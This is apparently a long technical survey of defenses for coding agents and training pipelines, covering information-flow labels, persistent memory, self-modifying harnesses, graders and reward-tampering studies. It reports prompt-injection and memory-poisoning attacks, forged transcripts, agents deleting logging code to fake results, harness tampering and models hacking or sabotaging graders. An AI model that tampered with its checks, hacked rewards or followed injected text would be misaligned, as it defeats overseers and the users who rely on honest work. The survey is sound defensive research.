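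On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with little change in usefulness. But this test accepted every policy expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the monotonic guarantee did not contribute to the result. The initial policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from writing a narrow policy before the agent read anything hostile. With a person reviewing the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to consider.

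An organisation can also set fixed rules that apply to every task, and a task policy cannot override their prohibitions. However, Shi and colleagues' algorithm passes any call that the fixed rules don't mention to the task policy, which may allow it. The algorithm therefore doesn't support their broader claim that the combined policy never allows more than the fixed one. An organisation needs explicit "forbid" rules for the grader and the permission settings.

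Progent does not control what happens inside an allowed call. It cannot stop a harmful edit to the date module, because the task requires edits there. Progent can run as a proxy that intercepts calls to external tools. This requires no change to the agent's code, but the proxy misses tools built into the agent. For a coding agent with a built-in file editor, the team would have to add Progent to the agent's code.

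### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and stores each extracted value in a variable, tagged with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

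For the date bug, the plan might be to fetch the page, have the quarantined model extract the date format, and write a function that uses it. The page cannot add a step that edits the permission settings, because the privileged model finished the plan without seeing the page.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo and keeps task performance comparable, but Shi and colleagues note that it affects usefulness and requires changes to the agent's internal design. A fixed plan suits tasks with predictable steps, which debugging often lacks because the error message from one test run determines what to try next.

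### A correct plan with a corrupted argument

Ji and colleagues found a way to attack CaMeL without changing its plan. In a simulated smart home, the owner asked the agent to grant door access to his daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But the attacker had added text with a different ID to the message. The quarantined model returned the attacker's ID, and the agent let the wrong person in.

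CaMeL's tags are meant to counter this kind of manipulation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* gives the example of an altered recipient address and concludes that the tags block the resulting flow of data. Ji and colleagues mention no policy on the door tool's arguments when they describe their attack, so it does not test CaMeL with a strict policy.

A strict policy would not have helped the owner either. If the door tool accepted only IDs from trusted sources, it would refuse both the attacker's ID and the daughter's, since they came from the same message. SEAgent would refuse the request for the same reason if the message tool were labeled "external" and "unfiltered". Tags can show that a value is untrustworthy, but the system needs another source, such as a stored list of family members or a question to the owner, to find the correct value.

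Progent's update rule has a similar gap. The first policy would have to allow access for any ID, because the request doesn't include one. After reading the message, the policy model might narrow the rule to the attacker's ID. The solver would accept this change automatically, because allowing one ID is narrower than allowing all.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data through the planner

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes but tracks labels throughout. Every message and tool result has a label for confidentiality and one for integrity. The label of the agent's context combines the labels of everything in it, as in Denning's lattice, and a policy engine checks labels before any consequential call. For the date bug:

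1. The developer's request is trusted, and so is the context at first.
2. The fetch tool returns an untrusted page. Adding its text to the context would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents. If it needs to know something about the page, it can ask a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format.
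4. When the model asks to write to the date module, the policy engine checks the labels of the context and the arguments.

FIDES hides a result only if it would change the context's label, so the agent can still read trusted files directly. CaMeL's privileged model cannot do this before it writes the plan. Hiding a result is a problem when the next action depends on the hidden text. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, and the agent cannot choose its next tool until it knows what the items are.

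With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against every planner in the study, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. These gains show that hiding untrusted text lets an agent finish work that the policy would otherwise block. With the checks off, hiding the text reduced usefulness by 6.3%.

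| System | What decides whether a call runs | AgentDojo attacks | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Path in the graph and labels on tools, agents and databases | Success fell from 39.1% to 0% | Sensitive actions after any unfiltered external read |
| Progent | Tool name and arguments | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Control over content within allowed calls |
| CaMeL | A fixed plan, then tags on each argument | Stopped nearly all | Steps that the plan did not anticipate |
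| FIDES | Labels on the context and arguments | Stopped all, with suitable policies | Direct sight of untrusted text |

The results are not a ranking, because the labels, policies and underlying agents differed.

### Label creep and controlled relabelling

If labels can only become less trusted, everything eventually becomes untrusted, a problem called label creep. Suppose the harness applies the low-water mark to the agent's context and gives the context's label to every file the agent writes. After the agent reads a ring 3 page, any update to its notes file makes the notes ring 3 as well. The next session starts by reading the notes, so it is in ring 3 before the developer types anything. The agent can then no longer edit the source file, which gives the developer a strong reason to switch the rule off.

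SEAgent limits the problem by clearing the graph and every agent's context after each round of work, which amounts to the clean restart that the low-water mark requires. It stores earlier requests and tool results with their sources. For a new request, a model selects the relevant entries by number. SEAgent then copies them into the context unchanged and redraws the links to their sources, so a web search doesn't restrict a later, unrelated edit.

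Data can bypass this arrangement by passing through a file. If the agent saves a page to disk in one round and reads it in a later one with a tool labelled "local", the main rule no longer applies, because it covers only external sources. Preventing this requires labelling files as well as tools.

The other remedy is controlled relabelling, in which a fixed procedure gives a less restrictive label to data that meets a stated condition. FIDES bases the condition on the data's type. Suppose the agent needs to know which of four date formats a service uses. The quarantined model reads the page and must return one of four permitted values. The software discards anything else, and the policy can treat the answer as trusted because none of the four values contains an instruction.

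The attacker can still choose which of the four values comes back. An answer with k possible values gives an attacker at most log₂ k bits of influence, which is 2 bits here. That is enough to make the agent use the wrong date format, which an ordinary test may catch, but not enough to describe a back door. A 200-character free-text summary offers far more room, so giving it a trusted label would undo most of the protection. The door ID is short and has a fixed format, but one wrong value is enough to let an intruder in. The condition for relabelling must therefore depend on both the number of possible values and the harm a wrong one could do.

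The agent must not be able to change the list of permitted formats or the rule that marks an answer as trusted, so both belong in ring 1. Relabelling should apply to one answer at a time. Marking Wikipedia as trusted would remove two false alarms, but anything people write there later would also be trusted.

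## Protecting memory, instruction files and the agent's own software

Labels that last for one session do not cover text that the agent saves for the next. Suppose the web page about date formats also contains the sentence "Run the setup script at this address before testing." On Monday, a rule on tool calls stops the agent from running the script because the agent has read unfiltered external text. But the agent also saves a summary of the page that includes the sentence in its notes file. On Tuesday, the harness loads the notes at the start of a new session. The sentence now looks like something the agent learned from experience, and nothing links it to the page, so the agent runs the script.

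Saving the note was therefore a form of delayed execution. A policy that treats the save as an ordinary file write checks only whether the agent may change the file, not how the text may affect a later session that loads it.

### What carries over between sessions

Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that, in all three, text an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the developer's user-level file was loaded in every project. Deleting the file did not fully remove the note, because a copy remained in the session transcript, which is the harness's saved record of messages and tool calls.

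*Bad Memory* (2026) planted hostile instructions in the persistent files of two agent systems, using four models, and then probed later sessions. Both systems were vulnerable to several attacks, including credential theft and unauthorised tool use. The success rate varied widely with the model and the sequence of the attack. A model could decline to follow an instruction but leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might act on it.

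Some agents in the study edited their own memory in response to an attack. They removed the instruction or added a security rule, but in some cases they moved the risky text to a more trusted location. An agent is therefore a poor reviewer of its own memory. A saved security rule is also only text in a prompt, so the agent may not follow it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested a rules file that forbade an agent from finishing with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 15% to 30%. The difference is only three runs, but the rule did not prevent the behaviour.

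Other saved items can have delayed effects too.

| Saved item | When it takes effect | Possible delayed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Note | At the start of the next session | An attacker's sentence becomes a standing instruction |
| Skill (a reusable procedure, sometimes with code) | When a later task calls for it | A release procedure also uploads the source code |
| Scheduled task | At a set time, perhaps with nobody watching | The agent fetches an attacker's page every night |
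| Settings | When the harness starts | The harness no longer asks for approval |
| Transcript | When the user resumes the session | A forged entry passes for the developer's request |

Skills can cause harm without an attacker. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) warns that temporary workarounds can become standing rules, and that even a successful task can produce a skill that does damage elsewhere. For example, the coding agent might get a test release to work by skipping a certificate check. If it saves the steps as a skill, a later session may skip the same check in production.

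Transcripts are especially sensitive because they include the developer's messages. Li and colleagues added a forged record to a saved session and resumed it. All three products loaded the record into the model's input as a user message, in all eight runs of each. They ignored records in the wrong format, so they checked format but not origin. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI also let the agent rewrite its own transcript. The attempt failed in Gemini CLI only because a filter on shell syntax happened to block the command.

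Li and colleagues do not consider these behaviours exploits, since each requires write access to the user's files, but a coding agent often has that access. Resuming a session did not restore its earlier permission mode, which is safer because a session that ran without approval prompts does not silently continue without them. A scheduled task did survive resuming in Claude Code, although it never ran during the non-interactive test.

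### From a new note to an approved one

The harness has to record where each note came from in a separate field that only the harness can write, because a note's text can include a false source. Li and colleagues showed this problem with a sub-agent that wrote a false sender line into its report to the parent agent. Claude Code rewrote the line, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that kept the line separate from the real label. In Codex CLI, the forged line looked the same as a genuine one.

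The harness can then give each note the ring of the agent's context at the time of writing:

ring(note) = ring(context)

A note that the agent writes after reading the web page belongs in ring 3. It cannot go in the existing notes file, which the influence graph put in ring 2 because the agent relies on it. Adding the note to that file would either give the page's text too much trust or cause label creep. Using two files avoids both problems. Approved notes go in a ring 2 file that loads automatically, and pending notes go in a ring 3 file that does not.

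The note from Monday would go through these steps:

1. The agent asks to save "The billing service sends dates as day/month/year. Run the setup script before testing."
2. The harness puts the note in the pending file and records the page's address, the session, the time and the tool call that fetched the page.
3. On Tuesday, the harness loads only approved notes, so the agent starts in ring 2 and can edit the source file. It can open the pending note if it needs to, but doing so moves it to ring 3.
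4. A review program, which runs under another account, converts the note to a fixed form with two fields, the name of a known service and one of four date formats. The instruction to run the script fits neither field, so the program drops it.
5. The program compares the claim with recent records from the billing service. A date such as 25/03/2026 is consistent with putting the day first and rules out putting the month first.
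6. The developer sees the claim, its source and the evidence, and approves it. The program writes the claim to the approved file with an expiry date and logs the promotion.

The note can move to ring 2 because the service's own records support it. The web page only suggested what to check.

Many useful notes do not fit a fixed form. "The payment tests fail unless you clear the cache first" is an instruction, and a person has to decide whether it is sensible. A model reviewer would be exposed to the same injected text. To reduce the number of reviews, the harness can write a note directly to the approved file when the agent's context is still in ring 2. This also lets the agent's own mistakes persist, so even these notes should expire.

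If the team later learns that a source was malicious, it has to find everything derived from that source. Surapani and colleagues include memory entries in their graph of where content came from, so a system can trace a tool call back through a note to a web page. Wei and colleagues say recovery must also cover skills, memory and caches derived from the bad material. Deleting one file is not enough, because copies can remain in transcripts.

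### Logs and transcripts that the agent cannot rewrite

Tracing a note back to its source requires a record that the agent cannot change. In the products Li and colleagues tested, the transcript also serves as the audit log, so the program being audited writes the log itself. They call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent, that links each action to the input that caused it.

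A logging service under a separate account can provide this. It accepts new entries and offers no operation for changing or deleting old ones. It can also make tampering visible by chaining the entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the service should regularly send the latest one to another machine.

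A securely stored log can still contain false entries or omit actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that a recorded action may differ from the one that ran, a discrepancy that agents exploited in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi recommend recording changes where they take effect and comparing the record with independent observations. For the coding agent, the kernel could report which files each process opened, and the service could compare that with the tool calls in the log. Numbering the entries helps reveal missing ones.

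Transcripts also need protection. The harness can store each record with an authentication code computed using a secret key that the agent cannot read. The code should cover the record's text, source, session and position. When a session resumes, the harness recomputes the codes and rejects any record whose stored code does not match, which would stop the forged user message.

A genuine transcript can still contain hostile text. Li and colleagues found that fetched content remained in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs that tested this. The harness therefore has to restore the context's ring together with its text. Otherwise, closing and reopening a session would move the agent from ring 3 back to ring 2 with the fetched content still in its context. Li and colleagues also recommend asking the user again before restoring scheduled tasks.

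### Agents that revise their own harness

Some systems let an agent improve its harness without changing the model's weights. The agent studies its failures, proposes changes to its instructions, tools or control code, and keeps those that raise its score. It may therefore have a legitimate reason to edit the software that enforces its limits.

Shah and Kathrotia write that the editable harness in such systems "must never control its own permission boundaries, grading harness, or audit logs". A revision must not have wider access to files, the network or other processes than its parent had. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that creating a capability must not confer authority. For example, if the coding agent writes a deployment tool, the tool does not come with the deployment credential.

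The rule has to cover more than the grader, as an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own code and compete on benchmarks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce false claims of tool use with a function that checked the agent's logs for special markers of tool use. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and scored highly without solving the problem.

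The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agent during self-modification, and they found that this kind of interference was more common when the agent could see the function. But the agent could still change the log that the function read. In the influence graph, the checker relied on the log, so the log needed to be in the same ring as the checker.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is common. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a model to search the published runs of five self-improving systems for edits that made results appear better without improving the agent, or that broke rules on access, records or procedure. In one illustration, two changed lines in a large revision replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the harness saves it. The model flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel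 Machine's iterations. The rates for the other systems ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, and suspect edits often persisted among the best agent's ancestors.

These rates are not counts of confirmed tampering, because nobody had verified labels for the real edits. In a separate test with planted examples, the same model found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be

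1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 48%

The model also missed about a quarter of the planted tampering, so the true rates could be higher or lower. The definition of tampering does not depend on intent, so the rates include accidental errors. The rates still suggest that a team should not rely on self-modifying agents not to tamper with the checks on them.

An attacker can also exploit the improvement process. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks, such as verifying encrypted web connections. The rules then affected later tasks that contained nothing malicious.

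### Tying credentials to an approved configuration

Even a permitted change can invalidate an earlier approval. Gertler and colleagues describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. An agent that rewrites its instructions or adds a tool raises the same problem, because the team approved the system as it was before the change.

Configuration attestation deals with this by tying the agent's credentials to the exact configuration that the team approved. A program outside the agent computes a fingerprint:

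d = H(model, standing instructions, tool list, permission settings, harness code)

For the coding agent, the process could work as follows:

1. The team approves a configuration and registers its fingerprint with the credential broker.
2. A launcher in ring 1 measures the configuration it is about to start. If the fingerprint matches, the broker gives the agent a short-lived token for making requests.
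3. The agent adds a tool to its harness. The launcher measures the configuration again and gets a different fingerprint.
4. The broker cancels the token. The agent cannot request a release until someone approves the new configuration.

The harness must not compute its own fingerprint, because a modified version could report the old one. Gertler and colleagues make the same point about configuration records, since an agent that can disable an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the record. They want a record of each run's starting configuration, every material change and the final state.

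Attestation confirms that a configuration is the approved one, but not that it is safe. It also misses changes outside the fingerprint. A company that hosts a tool could alter the tool's behaviour without changing its description, and a model provider could update a model without changing its name. Approved notes are difficult to cover because every promotion cancels the agent's credentials if the fingerprint includes them, but a note can change the agent's behaviour undetected if it doesn't. One solution is for the review program to register a new fingerprint whenever it promotes a note.

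Self-modification can also multiply an agent's authority when several versions run at once. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* against giving each successor a fresh copy of the original grant. If an agent with a budget of $100 creates three successors that each inherit the full amount, the four can spend $400 in total. If a policy requires two approvals, an agent and its successor might supply both. The broker should therefore keep one budget for an agent and all its successors, and count their approvals as one.

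Rolling back to an earlier version needs similar care, because it should not restore a spent budget or a withdrawn permission. Shah and Kathrotia add that an old version's test scores become unreliable once the team tightens its permission rules, so the team should test that version again before using it.

### Harmless edits that add up

Gertler and colleagues describe what they call progressive envelope degradation. An agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and later turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each step on its own may not show the full loss of control. Shah and Kathrotia's rule would catch this sequence because the later steps directly widen the agent's permissions.

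Other sequences of revisions leave every permission rule unchanged. Suppose one revision makes the harness cache a summary of each web page to avoid fetching pages twice. A later revision adds the cache folder to the places where the harness looks for skills, so that the agent can find useful procedures faster. Each revision might pass its own review, but together they let anyone who controls a web page write standing instructions for the agent.

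The team can find this path by rerunning the influence graph on the complete revised harness, because the graph now has a chain from the web page to the skills. If A(H) is the set of changes that any subject can cause under harness H, directly or through such chains, revision k should satisfy

A(Hₖ) ⊆ A(H₀)

where H₀ is the version that people approved. Progent's subset test makes a similar comparison for tool calls, but it would miss this case because the list of allowed calls stays the same.

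Comparing each revision with the approved version matters whenever a test tolerates small losses, because Wei and colleagues show that these losses can add up. If revision i may raise the error rate on an earlier task by at most εᵢ, the total increase after k revisions can be as high as ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ. With a tolerance of 0.05 per revision on a scale from 0 to 1, ten accepted revisions could raise the error rate by 0.5.

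In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate that addresses this for task performance. When the agent writes a new behavioural rule, a program outside the agent tests it by replaying up to three earlier failures and two protected cases, which are sessions where something had worked. The rule must improve at least one failure by 0.05 and must not lower any measured score by 0.05 or more. Because rules that work separately may conflict, the program also replays all the stored cases with every accepted rule in force.

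The gate rejected 383 proposals after replay. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. A system that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have kept all 211. The gate does not defend against an agent that tries to bypass it, and its scores measured task performance rather than permissions. It also lets a proposed rule influence the agent during the trial, so the trial needs to run in a sandbox if the rule could have dangerous effects.

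### How much learning the restrictions cost

Forbidding all self-modification would be simpler, but it would also prevent useful improvements. Wei and colleagues cite a test on spreadsheet tasks in which harness revisions raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, from 29.9% to 76.5%. It would be useful to know how much of such a gain remains when the agent cannot modify its permissions, graders or logs.

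Shah and Kathrotia's experiment suggests that much of it can. They kept the grader outside the harness and compared two ways of revising it. One rewrote all four parts freely. The other changed one part at a time and kept only changes that passed validation and stayed within a cost limit. On 40 new coding tasks, the original harness solved 5.0%, the free rewrite 42.5% and the gated version 40.0%. The gated version solved one task fewer than the free rewrite but used about a tenth as many tokens per task. The gate tested performance and cost, so the experiment does not show how a strict permission review would affect either.

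Tayebati and colleagues also found that agents scored higher on tasks when they could modify themselves through the gate than when they could not modify themselves at all. This held in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. They did not test an agent that could keep every rule it wrote, so the study cannot show how much useful learning the gate prevented.

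Any limit on what an agent can modify will block some useful changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, another line of agents improved the logging of tool use, and a later version reduced the false claims somewhat without defeating the check. A ban on editing any log would have blocked that improvement as well as the sabotage. It is better to let the agent change its own working logs while the checker reads a separate record that the agent cannot alter. Similarly, a team could automatically accept revisions to how the harness shortens old messages, provided they pass the tests and add no new path to the influence graph. People would then review only new tools, new sources of instructions and anything else that adds a path.

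## Protecting training data, graders and model weights

Changing the harness leaves the model the same, but a training job produces a different model. Suppose the team tests the coding agent and then lets it submit training jobs. The agent adds examples to the training data, and the team replaces the old model with the newly trained one. The account, tools and permission settings stay the same, so the new model has every permission the old one had, even though the team granted those permissions based on tests of the old model.

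A change to the weights is also harder to review than a change to the harness. A reviewer who compares two weight files sees only billions of slightly different numbers. Wei and colleagues point out that people can read instructions and code and compare versions directly, but may need controlled experiments to explain why two checkpoints behave differently.

The team can prevent a successor model from inheriting permissions by granting them to a particular checkpoint instead of to the agent's account. Configuration attestation does this if the fingerprint covers the model's weights and not only its name. The successor then starts in ring 3 with no credentials and moves to ring 2 after passing its own evaluation.

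### Who may touch each stage

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The pipeline runs as follows:

training data → training code → grader → optimiser → checkpoint → evaluation → deployment

The data supplies the tasks, the training code runs the model on them, and the grader scores each attempt. The optimiser then adjusts the weights. In simplified form:

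θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + η ∇E[R(τ)]

Here θ is the weights, τ an attempt, R the grader's score and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. A subject that can change R, η or the tasks can change θ without write access to any checkpoint. The grader and the training data are therefore in ring 1 with the checkpoint, and the training settings belong there too. The chain can also form a loop, because a deployed model may grade the next model or write its training data.

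One workable allocation for the coding agent's company looks like this.

| Stage | Who may read | Who may write | Who may execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Agent, reviewers, training job | Publishing procedure, after approval | Nobody; the job loads it as data |
| Training code | Agent, reviewers, training job | Publishing procedure, after approval | Training job |
| Grader | Its maintainers and the grading service | Publishing procedure, after two approvals | Grading service, at the request of the agent or the training job |
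| Optimiser settings | Agent, reviewers, training job | Publishing procedure, within fixed limits | Training job |
| Checkpoint | Training job, evaluation service, serving system | Training job, as new files only | Evaluation service and serving system |
| Evaluation | Evaluators | Evaluators | Evaluation service |
| Deployment | Release program | Release program, after two approvals | Serving system |

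The agent cannot write to any of these objects directly. It can still experiment with edited training code in a sandbox, using a small model and no production weights. Any code it adds to the real training job runs with that job's rights, which include access to the weights. Some checkpoint formats can also contain code that runs when a program loads the file, so permission to read these files also allows a program to execute that code.

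### A grader the agent can run but not read

The agent needs scores to tell whether a training change helps. If it can also read the grader, it can raise the score without improving anything. Suppose the grader checks a date function on ten dates. An agent that has seen them can write a function that returns the right answers for those ten dates and fails on every other date. Write restrictions don't prevent this, because the agent never modifies the grader.

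A grading service under a separate account works like a Multics gate. The agent submits an answer, and the service runs the grader and returns a score. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. This prevents edits, but an agent that can read the grader can still see its test cases, so the service should also hide the file. Wei and colleagues let an agent revise its own provisional checks, but not the final assessment or the records that determine the result. Under this rule, the coding agent can write any number of its own tests.

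Scores leak information about hidden answers. Each pass-or-fail result can reveal up to one bit, so an agent with unlimited attempts can gradually work out the answers. The grading service should limit attempts and report totals instead of results for each test.

The model can also influence the grader without modifying the grader's code, because the grader has to read what the model writes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. If the grader is a language model, a note to the reviewer works like a prompt injection. Removing comments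 before grading would stop the model from influencing the grader through comments, but not through the rest of its output.

The grader should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that models often write out before they act. People and monitoring programs read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, and if the grader reads it too, training may teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought because of several misconfigurations. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders also had access to the chain of thought by mistake in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Under a mandatory rule, the harness would strip the reasoning before the grader's process receives anything, so a wrong setting in one environment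 could not restore it.

If a monitor's alerts lower the model's reward, the model has an incentive to avoid triggering alerts instead of avoiding the behaviour they are meant to detect. Anthropic modified its monitor for training environments to avoid creating this incentive. Developers also want graders to penalise cheating, so a reasonable compromise is to let the grader penalise the cheating it can detect and to keep at least one monitor whose output goes to people and never to the optimiser.

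### Proposing, approving and applying a training change

Clark and Wilson's separation of duty suits training well because the permitted changes are few. Suppose the successor model often confuses day and month, and the coding agent wants to add 500 date problems to the training data:

1. The agent writes the problems to a proposal folder in ring 2, with a reason and the results of a small sandboxed experiment.
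2. A checking program confirms that the agent may propose changes to this dataset, that the files have the right format, and that the proposal touches neither the grader nor the evaluation tasks.
3. A reviewer who had no part in the proposal reads a sample and approves it. The approval is a digital signature over the proposal's fingerprint, so any later edit makes it invalid.
4. A certified procedure copies the approved files into ring 1 and starts the training job with settings inside fixed limits.
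5. The job saves the result as a new checkpoint. A signing service outside the job records which data, code, grader, settings and parent checkpoint went into it.
6. The evaluation service tests the checkpoint and signs the result. The release program deploys the checkpoint only if both records are valid and two people approve.

The record in step 5 could have the form

s = Sign(H(data), H(code), H(grader), H(settings), H(parent), H(checkpoint))

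where H is a cryptographic fingerprint. The signature shows who vouched for the files and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the 500 problems are correct or harmless. The agent must also have no access to the signing key, or it could vouch for its own work.

Reproducible builds can expose a compromised build machine, which a signature check would miss. Two independent machines compile the same source and should produce identical files. This works for training code but less well for weights, because large training runs split arithmetic across many processors, and small differences in the order of operations change the result. Repeating a whole run would also double its cost. A team can instead repeat a short segment between two saved checkpoints and check that the results are close, although an attacker could hide a change small enough to fall within the tolerance.

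Two-person approval helps most when the two people are likely to miss different things. If each independently misses a harmful change 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time. If they rely on the same automated summary and it omits the change, the second approval adds almost no protection.

Isolated evaluation means that the evaluation service has tasks that neither the agent nor the training job can read. Secrecy is not enough if the team reuses the tasks, because choosing the best of many candidates on one set of tasks favours candidates that happen to suit that set. Wei and colleagues give a bound for fresh tasks. If a system compares up to K candidates in each of T rounds, using m new tasks per round, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate satisfies

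true change in error ≤ measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

With 10 candidates, 20 rounds, 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.13, so a candidate must reduce the measured error rate by more than 13 percentage points before the team can be confident that it is an improvement. With 10,000 tasks, the threshold is about 4 points. Wei and colleagues derive the bound for harness revisions, but the same statistics apply to checkpoints. Few teams can write thousands of new tasks for every round, so most evaluations give weaker assurance than this.

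### Experiments on reward tampering

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether a model would change its own grader if it could. They first trained the model on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly sophisticated cheating. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then put the model in a new setting where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also edited the tests to hide the change. A comparison model without the special training never edited the reward code in 100,000 trials.

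The curriculum was artificial and the model is now old, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems. But a low rate can still matter in training because there are so many attempts. At 0.14%, a million such attempts would include about 1,400 edits to the reward code, and each successful edit would reinforce the behaviour. A rule against writing to that file would have stopped all 45 edits in the experiment.

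Such a rule does not stop a model from fooling a grader that it cannot edit. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), where reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They gave a model documents that described some hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were known to be vulnerable. One hack ended the test program early with an exit code that signalled success.

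As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one, the researchers asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. This matters for permissions because the successor in the running example might well be maintaining graders, and here a flaw in one grader had produced a model less fit to work on others. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in those environments reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model kept hacking.

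In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger version of the experiment. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in earlier runs or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, break out of its sandbox and repeatedly try to get around monitoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Anthropic's post gives no trial counts or rates, and another language model simulated all the tool results. The experiment is therefore evidence that such training can make a model misbehave in these ways, but it can't be used to estimate how often a deployed model would attack its grader.

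### What developers say they do

Anthropic's account of its training shows that graders are hard to keep sound at scale. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its review system could vet them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings.

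OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argue that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

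Several of the guidelines correspond to the controls above. Agents and people should both check the training environments for flaws, graders should not see the chain of thought, and records of agents' actions should go into storage where entries cannot be edited once written. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, another guideline is that developers should be able to find everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading. Without a record of these uses, a team that withdraws a bad model may still be training on its output.

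The approval process separates some duties. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a different team member must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The separation is incomplete because the guidelines also make the research leadership responsible for the run. Unless different people fill the two roles, one reviewer is judging their own run. The other reviewers' power to veto the run reduces this problem, but those reviewers work for the same company.

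OpenAI's written rules for stopping a run have become stricter. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a system that alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. An automatic pause is safer at night or when several alerts arrive together, but staff can prevent it by acknowledging an alert without resolving it, so the rule still depends on what they do next. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

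Both companies also report tighter isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a network perimeter. It also describes a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and requires internal services to verify each other's identity.

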